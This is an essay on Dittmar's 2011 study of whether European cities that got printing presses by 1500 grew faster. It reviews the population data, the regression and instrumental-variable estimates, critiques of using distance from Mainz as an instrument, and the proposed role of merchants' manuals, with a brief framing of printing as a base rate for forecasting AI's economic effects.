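# Dittmar's 2011 study of printing and city growth, and what it can show about AI and economic growth

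## What Dittmar measured and how printing cities grew

Johannes Gutenberg developed the movable-type printing press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Over the next fifty years, printers took the technology to about two hundred European cities, and the price of books fell by two-thirds. Historians commonly rank printing among the most revolutionary inventions. Economists who looked for its effects on national productivity and income per person found no evidence of them, and some concluded that books were too small a part of the economy to matter.

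In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that had none, and asked which grew faster afterwards. In a column with the same title, he likened the puzzle of why printing left no visible mark on productivity statistics to a similar one about computers, which had left none until the mid-1990s.

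Many people who forecast the effects of AI treat it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Printing may have been an early example, so forecasters could use Dittmar's estimates as a base rate, meaning a starting point drawn from how often or how strongly something happened in comparable past cases.

### Counting presses and people

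Dittmar combined three sources to identify the cities that had presses. The largest is the Incunabula Short Title Catalogue, a British Library database of books printed before 1501, with 27,873 records and 196 identifiable cities. Two histories of printing, one by Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin and one by Colin Clair, added nine more. The total of 205 is 11% of the 1,811 historic cities in the fifteen modern countries he tabulated. Italy had 56 printing cities, Germany 40, France 39 and England three.

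Dittmar's study records whether a city had a press, but not how many it had. Dittmar could find the number of working presses for only a few places, and the catalogue misses most of the pamphlets, booklets and other short-lived items that made up a large share of printers' output.

The population figures come from a compilation that Paul Bairoch, Jean Batou and Pierre Chèvre published in 1988, usually called the Bairoch data. The compilers listed the 2,204 European cities that reached 5,000 inhabitants at some time between 1000 and 1800, then looked for each city's population at every century mark up to 1700 and in 1750, 1800 and 1850. Only 631 cities have a figure for 1500 and only 400 have one for 1400, so just 135 of the 205 printing cities enter the main comparison for 1500–1600. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) point out in *Medieval Cities Through the Lens of Urban Economic Theories*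 that the data include few small cities in the early years. The comparison therefore leans towards places that were already large or well documented.

Income per person would be the natural thing to measure, but nobody has figures for individual cities in this period. The wage data Dittmar considered cover 20 cities, and only eight of them as far back as the early 1400s. All eight later got presses, so there are no cities without presses to compare them with.

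One argument for using population instead is that deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so a city grew only if it drew migrants, who came largely for wages and opportunities. Economic theory also supports using population. In a Malthusian economy, extra output ends up supporting more people rather than richer ones, so better technology in towns increases their population. Buringh (2021) adds in *Urbanisation Hub* that city sizes are among the few "more or less reliable" figures for the pre-industrial age. Still, a larger population does not prove that the average inhabitant of a printing city became richer or more productive.

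Buringh's "more or less" matters because the errors in city population estimates can be large. The economic historian Eric Chaney (2020), in *Modern Library Holdings and Historic City Growth*, calls many of the existing estimates "educated guesses" with errors of 30% or more, and cites Bairoch's own volume in support. *Paul Bairoch*, a set of slides on Bairoch's methods, gives smaller margins of error for European cities, about 20% for 1300–1500 and 10% for 1550–1800. It also describes the technique of multiplying a city's area by an assumed density.

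Pfister's *Urban population in Germany, 1500–1850* (2020) explains how historians make such guesses for Germany. Before about 1740 the authorities rarely counted inhabitants. They listed hearths, taxpayers or men fit for military service, and historians multiply those counts to estimate the population. Where a source gives only hearths, Pfister assumes five people per hearth. Studies of households suggest about four, but the higher multiplier allows for lodgers and poor families whom the lists left out. Other historians start from the number of baptisms and assume a birth rate. Bairoch and his colleagues then rounded the results to the nearest thousand, which alone can introduce an error of 10% for a town of 5,000.

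Experts disagree even about whether Seville grew or shrank before 1500. In one widely used dataset, which draws heavily on Bairoch's, the city shrinks from 70,000 people in 1400 to 45,000 in 1500. The historian Jan de Vries put the 1500 figure at 25,000. But according to local research cited in Chaney (2022), a later version of *Modern Library Holdings and Historic City Growth*, the city grew by roughly a third between 1405 and 1486.

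Chaney also estimated how much error the Bairoch growth rates contain by comparing them with de Vries's. For 1500–1600 he found a reliability ratio of 0.78, meaning that about 78% of the variation in recorded growth reflects real differences between cities and the rest is noise. He thinks the true ratio is probably lower because the two compilers sometimes relied on the same information. A newer dataset, *European urban population, 700–2000*, reassesses the older sources for 2,262 settlements and fills gaps with estimates for each city, so it also depends partly on informed guesswork.

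Random errors in growth rates would make Dittmar's comparison less precise but would not favour printing cities. Errors in the starting populations are a bigger problem, because he also uses those figures to decide which cities are similar.

### Printing cities against similar cities

Dittmar measures growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a city's later population to its earlier one. Small values are close to percentages, but the difference increases as growth gets larger, so 0.19 log points is about 21% and 0.58 is about 79%. The unit is convenient because the figures for successive centuries can be added.

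Before any adjustment, printing cities grew by 0.27 log points between 1500 and 1600 and other cities by 0.07, on averages weighted toward larger cities. The gap of 0.20 varied widely across Europe. It was 0.95 in England, where only two printing cities had usable figures, and 0.51 in Spain, but only 0.04 in Germany and 0.02 in Italy, the two countries with the most presses. Dutch printing cities grew more slowly than other Dutch cities. From 1500 to 1800, the overall gap was only 0.07.

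These raw gaps mix printing with everything else that set the cities apart, above all size. Printing cities in the comparison averaged about 23,500 inhabitants in 1500, against about 7,200 elsewhere, and large cities tended to grow slowly. Dittmar therefore used regression with controls, a method that estimates the contribution of several characteristics at once. The figure for printing then reflects the difference between cities that are alike on the other characteristics. His controls were:

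- population at the start of the period, and the country
- whether the city was a capital, had a university or stood on a Roman site
- whether it lay on a navigable river or was an Atlantic, Mediterranean or Baltic port
- how far regional institutions protected property from arbitrary rulers
- the number of editions printed there per inhabitant

With all of these controls, printing cities grew 0.07 log points more than similar cities in 1400–1500, a difference that chance could easily produce. They grew 0.19 more in 1500–1600, 0.26 more in 1500–1700, and 0.30 more in 1500–1800. These last three estimates are statistically significant at the 99% level.

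European cities in Dittmar's data grew by an average of 0.27 log points in the 1500s, which implies about 0.22 for a typical city without a press. At that rate, a city of 10,000 people in 1500 would have about 12,460 a century later. With the extra 0.19 log points associated with a press, it would have about 15,070. The difference is about 2,600 people, or slightly under 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. In the same regression, a navigable river was associated with 0.18 log points of extra growth, an Atlantic port with 0.34 and being a capital with 0.95.

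Dittmar found no evidence that printing cities had an earlier growth advantage, but his estimates don't rule one out. The estimate for 1400–1500 is 0.07, with a standard error of 0.08. Two standard errors on either side give a rough 95% range of about −0.09 to 0.23, which includes the 0.19 that printing cities gained in the following century. The 1400–1500 period also includes some years after cities got presses, since the average printing city got its press in 1476 and had nearly a quarter of a century to benefit by 1500.

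Errors in the population data also affect the control for size. If a compiler set a city's 1500 population too low, its recorded growth to 1600 will be too high. Across many cities, such errors make small places appear to grow faster than they did, so the regression will predict too little growth for large cities. Since printing cities were mostly large, some of their growth above that prediction will be wrongly attributed to printing. This bias cannot account for the whole result, because the same problem affects the 1400–1500 regression, which produced an estimate of only 0.07. But it is a reason for caution about the long-run figure in particular, where the raw gap is 0.07 and the estimate after adjusting for size and other characteristics is 0.30.

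In the main sample, printing more books was only weakly associated with faster city growth. Among the cities with the fullest population records, that link disappears, although the advantage of having a press rises to about 0.3. Dittmar inferred that unrecorded pamphlets and price lists mattered, as did the subjects of the books. This is plausible because the catalogue leaves out so much, but the same pattern would appear if a press was a sign that a city was lively for reasons that had little to do with books.

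On these estimates, the effect of printing looks more like a one-time rise in city size than a lasting increase in growth. Printing cities gained most of their lead, 0.19, in the first century, then roughly 0.07 and 0.04 in the next two. If they had kept gaining 0.19 a century, their lead would have reached 0.57 by 1800, which is above the range of about 0.12 to 0.48 consistent with the data.

The continued spread of printing and the Thirty Years War both complicate that reading. Presses kept spreading after 1500, and by the middle of the sixteenth century the technique was no longer a trade secret. Many of the comparison cities presumably acquired presses, and a gap between early and late adopters can stop widening even if printing keeps helping both. The Thirty Years War of 1618–1648 depopulated prosperous German cities. Dittmar does not treat the war as unrelated to printing, because printing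 had helped spread the religious division behind it.

### Each city against its own past

Controls can only deal with differences that someone has recorded. A city might have had an enterprising merchant class or good roads that appear in no dataset. Dittmar's second method, difference-in-differences, handles lasting advantages of this kind by asking whether printing cities sped up more than other cities did. He applied it to the 202 cities with a population figure for every century from 1300 to 1800, of which 83 were printing cities. In simplified form the equation is:

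growth of city *i* in century *t* = θ*ᵢ* + δ*ₜ* + α*ₜ*T*ᵢ* + γX*ᵢₜ* + ε*ᵢₜ*

θ*ᵢ* is the city's underlying growth rate, which accounts for any permanent advantage, and δ*ₜ* is the effect common to all cities in a given century. T*ᵢ* equals 1 for a printing city and 0 otherwise. X*ᵢₜ* represents the controls, including population and separate effects for each country in each century, and ε*ᵢₜ* is the unexplained remainder. The main quantity of interest is α*ₜ*, the extra growth of printing cities in a given century compared with 1300–1400.

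The table gives Dittmar's estimates of α*ₜ* in log points, with standard errors in brackets, for all 202 cities and then for ports and other cities separately.

| Century | All 202 cities | 45 ports | 157 other cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | 0.09 (0.16) | 0.27 (0.38) | −0.04 (0.16) |
| 1500–1600 | 0.34 (0.15) | 1.39 (0.42) | 0.10 (0.15) |
| 1600–1700 | 0.13 (0.16) | 0.73 (0.34) | −0.01 (0.17) |
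| 1700–1800 | 0.19 (0.14) | 0.84 (0.42) | 0.00 (0.15) |

For the full set of cities, the timing fits the idea that printing helped cities grow. Printing cities show little sign of a growth advantage before 1500, a jump of 0.34 in the following century, and no statistically significant advantage after 1600. The jump remains when Dittmar leaves out German cities (0.39), Italian and Dutch cities (0.41) or everything east of the Elbe (0.34), so none of these regions alone accounts for it.

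The estimates for the later centuries, 0.13 and 0.19, are positive but not statistically significant. Their standard errors are large enough that printing cities may have had either no further growth advantage or a large one. The test is much better evidence for when growth took off than for whether the faster growth lasted.

The choice of base century also matters. The Black Death struck Europe in 1347–1352 and killed about 40% of Western Europe's population, according to Jedwab and colleagues. If the plague hit future printing cities harder than other cities, their growth in every later century would look better by comparison. The small estimate for 1400–1500 is some evidence against this for the full sample.

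In the abstract, Dittmar also gives a figure of "60% faster" growth for printing cities, and in the conclusion he gives a range of 20 to 78 percentage points. The top of that range comes from a separate estimate of 0.58 log points, which uses a city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable.

### The sixteen ports

In 1500–1600, the extra growth of printing cities was much larger among ports, as the right-hand columns of the table show. It was 1.39 log points among ports, a fourfold difference in size, and 0.10 among the other 157 cities, with a standard error larger than the estimate. Among those other cities, it was essentially zero for the next two centuries. Only 16 of the ports were printing cities, but by a rough calculation they account for three-quarters of the full-sample result. Averaging those 16 cities at 1.39 with the 67 other printing cities at 0.10 gives about 0.35,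 almost exactly the estimate for the full sample.

So the finding is mainly about seaports. There could still be an inland effect of ordinary size, since the range around the 0.10 estimate extends to about 0.4, but these data do not establish one. In the ports, the advantage also persisted after 1600, which a one-time rise in city size would not easily explain.

Dittmar's explanation is that printed manuals of arithmetic and bookkeeping were most valuable where merchants had cheap transport by water. Atlantic trade is the obvious alternative explanation. Ships began crossing to the Americas and rounding Africa to Asia in the 1490s, just as the first generation of presses was becoming established. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson showed in 2005 that cities in the countries trading across the Atlantic outgrew the rest of Western Europe after 1500. Chaney, who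 uses the yearly deaths of known authors as a proxy for city growth, finds that this lead became statistically clear in 1548, in the middle of the century when printing cities pulled ahead.

Dittmar tested whether Atlantic trade could explain the growth he attributed to printing. His regressions allow Atlantic ports a different growth rate in each century. They also compare cities with others in the same country, so growth shared by all of Spain or England is not counted as an effect of printing. Leaving out English cities, including London, does not change the results. Among ports, those on the Atlantic had no detectable growth advantage over the others in 1500–1600 once he accounted for printing (the estimate is −0.24). Printers also do not seem to have chosen cities for their maritime wealth. By 1500 they had set up in 36% of the ports and 43% of the other cities, and they passed over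 Bordeaux, Marseilles, Bremen and Dublin.

These are good answers, and they rule out the simplest version of the objection, that the printing ports were just the Atlantic ports. They are weaker against the possibility that a few harbours won most of the new ocean trade and also happened to have presses, because Dittmar's Atlantic variable gives a major colonial trading harbour the same value as a minor port on the same coast. The −0.24 estimate has a standard error of 0.52, so the Atlantic effect could still be substantial in either direction. The comparison is also within countries, so only countries that had ports both with and without presses contribute to it, and the 45 cities are split into very small groups.

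Missing data weaken the evidence further. Chaney notes that Acemoglu and his co-authors had to drop Nantes, Rotterdam, Liverpool and Cadiz from their analysis because the Bairoch data lack figures for these ports in some centuries. Dittmar drew his 202 cities from the same data and had a similar requirement for complete figures, so his test probably omits these Atlantic ports too.

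## Distance from Mainz as a test of cause and effect

Printers may have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway. A full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, so most printers needed a backer as well as customers. Someone choosing where to open a shop in 1475 could see signs of coming growth that no dataset records. If printers followed such signs, presses would turn up in growing cities even if they caused none of the growth.

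The historians whom Dittmar cites emphasize the role of chance in where printers settled. Colin Clair described many early printers as "nomads, trusting to luck to find a backer", and 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500. But printers also looked for large and steady demand, which they often found in university towns and seats of government. Because they may have chosen cities that would have grown anyway, Dittmar used an instrumental variable to estimate printing's effect on growth.

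### Why distance might work

Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects who adopts a technology but affects the outcome only through that adoption. The ideal instrument would be a lottery for free presses, because winning and losing cities would differ only by luck, and a later gap in their growth would have to come from the presses.

The case for distance rests on how difficult it was to cast metal type. Type had to be hard, resist corrosion and keep its exact shape as it cooled, which took a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony. Gutenberg and his associates kept the recipe secret. When one of his partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the man's house to take apart a press before the heirs could get it. The earliest known published instructions date from 1540.

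Until then, the technique spread when people who knew it moved. Nearly all the printers who set up shops across Europe before 1500 were Germans, and most had trained with Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. Travel was expensive, and a printer who found a profitable town had little reason to move on. Other things being equal, a city near Mainz was therefore more likely to get a press early.

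The method also requires that distance from Mainz affected city growth only through printing. Nobody can test this directly, but Dittmar tried to make it more believable by controlling for latitude, longitude and the product of the two, along with city size, ports, rivers and most of his earlier controls.

### The estimate and the "60%" figure

Dittmar ran two regressions on 410 cities, measuring distance as the natural logarithm of kilometres. The coefficient for having a press by 1500 was −0.06, so a city twice as far from Mainz was about 4 percentage points less likely to have one. The coefficient for growth in 1500–1600 was −0.03, so a city twice as far away grew by about 0.02 log points less. If distance slowed growth only by making a press less likely, dividing one coefficient by the other gives the effect of a press:

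effect of a press = effect of distance on growth ÷ effect of distance on adoption = −0.03 ÷ −0.06 = 0.5

With unrounded figures the answer is 0.58 log points, or about 79%, with a standard error of 0.29.

Dividing by 0.06 magnifies the effect about 17 times, along with any error in it. If a third of the −0.03 came from some other advantage of being near Mainz, such as better trade routes, the estimate would fall from 0.58 to about 0.4.

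The estimate is also very imprecise. Its rough 95% range runs from 0.01 to 1.15, meaning that a press made a city somewhere between 1% and 216% larger. Even that range may be too narrow. Cities in one country share rulers, wars and harvests, so they are not independent evidence. Dittmar sensibly allowed for this by clustering the standard errors by country, but he had only about fifteen countries, and the usual formula tends to understate uncertainty with so few groups. A common correction for fifteen groups widens the range to about −0.04 to 1.20, which includes zero, so the result is no longer significant at the 95% level.

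This estimate is the closest to the abstract's "60% faster", which Dittmar does not derive anywhere in the main text. The 60% may be 0.58 log points read loosely as a percentage and rounded up. Anyone who quotes it alone is relying on a figure near the upper, less certain end of his range of 20 to 78 percentage points, since the ordinary regression gives only the bottom of that range.

The instrumental estimate, 0.58, is also oddly high. It is twice the ordinary regression estimate for cities with full population records (0.29) and three times the main one (0.19). If printers had picked cities that were already set to grow, the ordinary regression would overstate the effect of printing, and the instrumental estimate should be lower.

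Dittmar suggests that a yes-or-no record of presses is a crude measure of a city's "print culture", which was probably richer near Mainz. If so, 0.58 measures the benefit of the whole culture, not of having a press. He also considers whether the cities near Mainz had more to gain. Northern Italy is the most likely example, but the estimate stays large, at 0.67, when he leaves out Italian cities. The gap could also be noise, since both ordinary estimates lie well inside the 95% range. Being near Mainz may also have helped cities in ways unrelated to printing.

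### Dittmar's own checks

If closeness to Mainz mattered only because of printing, it should not have helped cities before printing existed. Dittmar reports no statistically significant link between distance and growth in 1400–1500 and a highly significant one in 1500–1600, and concludes that the relationship emerged after Gutenberg. The coefficients don't show this, because the earlier one (−0.05) is larger in magnitude than the later one (−0.03). The earlier one is insignificant only because its standard error is 0.04, compared with 0.01 for the later century. Using −0.05 in the same division would give presses an apparent effect of about 0.8 log points in a century when most cities had no press until the last 25 years.

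The drop in the standard error is suspicious. The sample grew from 269 cities to 410, which would normally shrink the error by about a fifth, but it fell by three-quarters even though growth rates varied about as much in both centuries. When Dittmar ran the later regression on just 85 German-speaking cities, the standard error rounded to 0.00. Clustering by only a handful of countries is known to risk standard errors this erratic.

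A footnote gives some evidence for Dittmar's view. In an earlier version of the paper, he compared cities only with others in the same country and found that those farther from Mainz grew faster in 1400–1500, though the difference was again not statistically significant. Comparing cities this way also makes the printing estimate for 1500–1600 slightly larger. So there is no consistent sign that cities near Mainz had a head start, but the data are too noisy to rule one out.

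Dittmar also repeated the analysis using distance from five other cities, for which he expected to find no effect. The table gives his estimates in log points. The standard errors for these five cities are approximations calculated from the t statistics he reports.

| Distance from | Estimated effect of a press | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mainz | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Amsterdam | −3.00 | 3.2 |
| London | 1.20 | 3.5 |
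| Paris | −14.25 | 119 |
| Venice | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Wittenberg | 2.21 | 3.5 |

Only Mainz gives a significant result, which Dittmar takes as evidence that Mainz was special. But four of the other estimates are too noisy to detect an effect of any believable size. The only precise one is for Venice. If distance from Venice were a valid instrument, that estimate would suggest that printing had little or no effect on growth. There is no strong reason to think it is valid, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the choice of Mainz.

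The noisy results are more useful as evidence about where presses went. An instrumental-variable estimate is usually this erratic when the instrument barely predicts adoption. So distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris or Wittenberg was probably a poor predictor of which cities had presses, unlike distance from Mainz.

### Zhao's critique

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, argues that distance from the place where an idea or technology began is a poor instrument for its spread. Most of Zhao's evidence concerns Wittenberg, where Martin Luther began the Protestant Reformation in 1517. The economists Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann used distance from Wittenberg as an instrument for Protestantism in 2009, with much the same reasoning as Dittmar's.

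Zhao first asked whether distance limited access to Luther's ideas. Between 1517 and 1530, printers in 63 cities published his work, and those near Wittenberg started no earlier than those far away. Basel, which is far from Wittenberg, had an edition by the end of 1517. When printers within 400 kilometres of Wittenberg and printers farther away issued the same pamphlet, the more distant editions came out about a month later on average. Zhao also points out that presses had reached more than 120 cities in 12 present-day countries by 1480. By then, a town that wanted a printer could look much closer than Mainz.

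The findings about Luther do not fully apply to printing. Anyone who could read a pamphlet had access to his ideas, but before 1540 a would-be printer had to learn typecasting from someone who knew how. The count for 1480 is more relevant, although apprentices spreading out from Mainz could have reached 120 cities and still left more presses near Mainz. Dittmar also found that among German-speaking cities still without a press in 1517, those nearer Mainz were no longer more likely to get one by 1600. We would expect this if the trade secret had leaked out, but also if most of the suitable towns near Mainz already had presses.

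Zhao attributes the link between distance from Wittenberg and Protestantism to spatial correlation. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so distance from almost anywhere will correlate with almost any regional pattern. To test this, Zhao took a regression by the economist Davide Cantoni that predicts which German cities had become Protestant by 1600, and replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places in turn. Distance from 24 of them was statistically significant, always with the same sign. Read as cause and effect, these results would mean that being near Rome or Vienna, both centres of Catholic power, made a city more likely to turn Protestant, as did being near an arbitrary point in the Black Forest.

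Replacing Wittenberg with other places in Becker and Woessmann's study reversed some of its conclusions. Protestantism appears to have raised literacy when the instrument is distance from Wittenberg, but to have lowered it when the instrument is distance from Rome or Geneva.

Zhao then simulated the problem in an imaginary square country. Each simulation had a true centre, which fully determined the outcome, and a false centre, which had no effect on it. Zhao sampled 1,000 locations and regressed the outcome on distance from the false centre, then repeated this 100,000 times with different locations. Distance from the false centre was statistically significant at the 95% level in 94% of trials. When the outcome spread from 50 centres, distance from an irrelevant point was still significant 68% of the time.

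The 94% figure comes from simulations in which geography determines the outcome exactly, so it is not the chance that Dittmar's result is false. Real city growth is noisy, and Dittmar controls for latitude and longitude. Those controls don't fully protect the result, because Cantoni's regression included them too. A better defence is that when Dittmar put distance from Mainz and distance from Wittenberg into the same regression, only distance from Mainz predicted where presses went. In Zhao's simulations, distance from a false centre likewise stopped being significant once the regression included distance from the single true centre.

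This supports the claim that presses spread out from Mainz, but it is much weaker evidence that closeness to Mainz affected growth only through printing. Zhao notes that places far from Wittenberg also tend to be far from Berlin, which independently affected German development. Once Zhao controls for distance from Berlin, Protestantism no longer appears to raise literacy. Distance from Mainz has a similar problem, because Mainz stands on the Rhine near Frankfurt and cities far from it were usually far from the Rhine trade as well.

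Zhao also cites a stricter standard for how well an instrument must predict adoption, which is usually measured with the F statistic. Dittmar's value of 20.7 is above the traditional threshold of 10, but econometricians argued in 2020 that ordinary significance tests are reliable only when the F statistic exceeds 100. Distance from Mainz is a weak instrument by that standard.

Zhao discusses Mainz in one paragraph of the main text and does not re-run Dittmar's growth regressions, so the paper raises serious doubts about Dittmar's estimate but does not overturn it. The paper is still a draft. Zhao deposited it in August 2023, the repository lists no later version, and there appears to be no published reply. Economic historians still use distance in this way. Caesmann's *Getting Religion* (2026) uses distance from administrative seats as an instrument for how often church inspectors visited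 parishes. That link is easier to defend because the inspectors had to make the journey each time.

### Protestantism and religious war

Religion is another possible link between distance from Mainz and city growth. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, used distance from Mainz to estimate how printing affected the Reformation. He found that cities with a press by 1500 were 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The abstract of the published version, Rubin (2014), gives only the 1600 figure, as at least 29 points.

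If presses made cities Protestant and Protestantism then helped them grow, the growth still came from printing, though not from manuals of arithmetic and bookkeeping, and Dittmar's estimate could still hold. The estimate would be unreliable if cities near Mainz were more likely to turn Protestant for reasons unrelated to their presses, because distance would then affect growth through Protestantism separately from printing.

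Dittmar responded by controlling for distance from Wittenberg as a proxy for Protestantism. The two Mainz coefficients stayed at −0.06 and −0.03. Rubin considers this substantial support for an effect of printing separate from the Reformation, but he notes that the proxy is imperfect because religion varied a good deal among cities far from Wittenberg, in southern Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and England. Cantoni found no positive link between Protestantism and the size of German cities from 1300 to 1800, which helps Dittmar's case, because if Protestantism did little for city growth, it cannot account for much of the 0.58.

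Rubin's results raise two further doubts about the instrument. In his ordinary regressions, the estimated effect of a press on Protestantism was 9 percentage points in 1560 and 11 in 1600. Using distance from Mainz made these estimates about five and three times as large, respectively. He explains that the Church was a major early customer for printers, which drew presses to cities that were slow to convert. This explanation is reasonable, but the same instrument has now produced surprisingly large estimates for two different outcomes, as it would if closeness to Mainz affected cities in ways other than through printing.

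Rubin also found no relationship between distance from Mainz and city growth in the sixteenth century. Dittmar's estimate depends on that relationship, which is the numerator of his fraction. Both results could be correct, because Rubin's check covered only regions where some cities converted and others did not, which leaves out Italy, Spain and England. Even so, the growth effect seems to depend on which parts of Europe are in the sample.

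Printing may also have harmed cities by helping to spread religious conflict. During the Thirty Years War, the output of German presses fell by roughly 80%, and parts of north-eastern Germany lost as much as 30% of their people. Leiden, a Dutch publishing centre, lost a third of its population when Spanish forces besieged it in 1573–1574. Dittmar argues that such losses may have offset the gains from printing, particularly in Germany and the Netherlands. If so, the benefits of printing were larger than his estimates, which also include some of the damage. But the Thirty Years War cannot fully explain why German printing cities had such a small lead, because they were only 0.04 log points ahead of other German cities in 1500–1600, before the war began.

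### Clocks and earlier skill

Towns that could build and maintain a mechanical clock before Gutenberg invented his press probably already had people with the skills to run and repair a press. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, studied 764 cities and estimated that those with a public mechanical clock by 1450 were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. About 60% of medieval and Renaissance clockmakers were blacksmiths, goldsmiths or locksmiths, and Gutenberg was a goldsmith.

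Towns did not get clocks at random either, so Boerner and colleagues used solar eclipses as an instrumental variable. They reason that places that saw at least two eclipses within a century took more interest in astronomy, built more astronomical instruments and so built clocks sooner. Eclipses cross Europe in broad bands, so this variable is open to Zhao's objection about regional patterns. The size of the effect is therefore doubtful, but the link between clockmaking and printing is plausible even without a reliable estimate.

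If skilled craftsmen attracted presses and also helped cities grow, Dittmar's ordinary comparison overstates printing's effect. He checked for something similar and found that presses in German-speaking lands were no more common near metalworking districts or iron mills. But a city's distance from an iron mill doesn't show whether it had craftsmen such as clockmakers.

Distance from Mainz does not solve this problem by itself, because skilled towns were spread unevenly across Europe. Clocks were common in the Low Countries, northern Italy and the independent cities of Germany, and rare in Spain, Portugal and southern Italy. Dittmar's controls for latitude and longitude should remove part of this pattern. If some of it remains, cities far from Mainz were short of skilled craftsmen as well as presses, and distance cannot be used to determine which shortage held back their growth.

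## How printing could raise growth, and by how much overall

Dittmar's explanation of how presses could have made cities grow is that printed textbooks taught skills merchants needed. Because books were costly to move, most of the benefit stayed in the city that printed them, and the better wages and opportunities there drew migrants.

### Textbooks, transport and migrants

Merchants in northern Italy had developed new methods of accounting, applied mathematics and cashless payment by the 1300s. These methods spread little before printing, according to *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), a preliminary draft by Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was written for young men who wanted to go into trade. Such books included problems on interest, currency conversion and dividing profits. Luca Pacioli published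 the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494, and printers issued hundreds of merchants' manuals between 1480 and 1550. The textbooks had an obvious market, but nobody knows how many merchants learned from them.

The evidence on transport is less clear. Books were heavy, and damp could ruin them. Contracts from the late 1500s between printers in Lyon and Poitiers, about 360 kilometres apart, allowed for transport to add 20% to the price of a book. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Dittmar gives the distance from Lyon to Medina del Campo as 280 kilometres, but it is roughly 900, so transport was cheaper per kilometre than his figures imply.

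A 20% surcharge seems too small to keep knowledge in one place. On the London School of Economics blog LSE Business Review, Dittmar and Seabold estimate that book prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century after Gutenberg. At that rate, a reader in Poitiers would have paid what a reader in Lyon had paid about eight years earlier.

Dittmar's case therefore depends more on print that stayed local. Pamphlets and booklets circulated less than bound books, people outside printing cities often didn't know what was available, and printers often reprinted a work instead of importing it. Dittmar also examined the holdings of the Bavarian State Library in Munich, which has the largest collection of books printed before 1501. The library holds a smaller share of the editions printed in cities farther from Munich. The same is true of Latin books alone, so language is not the reason. But the library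 acquired many of its books long after they were printed, so its holdings are only a rough guide to the original trade.

Qiyi Charlotte Zhao reached a different view of the trade using data on individual books. Zhao argues, in the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025), that the costs of printing led to varied products and "prolific trade" rather than "localized production". If so, readers in cities without presses shared much of the benefit, and access to books explains less of the printing cities' lead.

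Personal contact would still have been local. Printers' workshops brought scholars, merchants and mechanics together, and presses attracted booksellers, translators and paper mills. Dittmar illustrates the new opportunities with Thomas Platter, who wandered Europe without money, began formal schooling at 18 and worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for his books. He became a wealthy schoolmaster, professor and printer.

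One man's life is weak evidence about migrants in general, and the wage data are mixed. Dittmar reports that in the few cities with data, the gap between skilled and unskilled wages widened after presses arrived. But in the LSE article, he and Seabold cite a large body of research that found this gap remarkably stable across Europe from the late 1300s through the 1700s. They found the clearest rise among Italian professors. The median professor earned no more than a skilled worker before printing, but professors' salaries rose sharply after presses reached Italy.

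### Business books and competing printers

In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) studied what printers in European cities published between 1454 and 1600, and how many firms competed in each city. The 2017 draft describes data on more than 295,000 publications. Cities that printed more merchants' manuals grew faster between 1500 and 1600, but Dittmar and Seabold found no robust link between growth and any other kind of printing.

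Competition lowered book prices. Nearly 40% of printing cities had only one firm. Each time another firm entered a city's market, local book prices fell by 25%, according to the LSE article, and by even more when the new firm ended a monopoly. This also supports the idea that books did not move easily between cities, because cheap imports would have kept prices down before the new firm arrived.

Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers to find changes in competition that were unrelated to a city's prospects. Dittmar (2013), in *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*, had assembled data on more than 7,000 printing firms, using information in the books they printed to identify when a firm passed to a widow or heir. In *New media, competition and growth* (2015), he reported that a firm's output fell sharply when its owner-manager died, but that new firms entered and the city's total output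 rose. The 2017 draft explains that local printers often colluded, and that a death could disrupt their collusion.

Dittmar and Seabold then used the deaths of printers who specialized in merchants' manuals as an instrumental variable, and found that the manuals increased city growth. The deaths of other printers had little effect on the supply of manuals and none on growth. In German cities, the deaths of printers who specialized in manuals also affected how many people in their late teens or early adulthood at the time went on to become notable in middle-class occupations. These deaths had no such effect on careers in the church or the nobility, as one would expect if the manuals taught commercial skills.

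This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of cities with and without presses. But only cities with printers of merchants' manuals could lose one, and those printers probably worked mostly in commercial centres, which may have grown for other reasons. The deaths of other printers only partly check for this, since they could happen in any city with printing.

### Useful knowledge and spoken languages

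Queiró (2018), in *Knowledge and Growth*, used library records of 5.5 million books published between 1450 and 1800 in ten western European countries, excluding Italy. He tested whether a city grew faster than usual for that city after it printed more books per inhabitant than usual. He controlled for anything that affected all cities in the same country at the same time.

Among cities that printed books, one at the 75th percentile of output grew about 0.17 log points a century faster than a city that printed none, which is close to Dittmar's 0.19. The relationship is just as strong when Queiró leaves out cities that printed nothing, so it does not depend only on whether a city had a press. It is less certain that printing caused the growth, because a city that was becoming more prosperous could have bought more books and also gone on growing.

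Only 12% of the records give a subject. Among these, books on technology and on business and finance had the strongest links to growth, about twice as strong as those for books on medicine and history. Books on religion and literature, which made up most of the sample, had no robust link.

However, the link for business and finance came entirely from books on finance, not from those on business, which include the accounting and commercial arithmetic texts that Dittmar emphasizes. Both findings could be right, because publishing on business and finance took off only in the 1700s and Queiró's data omit Italy, where the new commercial methods began. Still, the statistical evidence for merchants' manuals comes mainly from Dittmar and his co-author.

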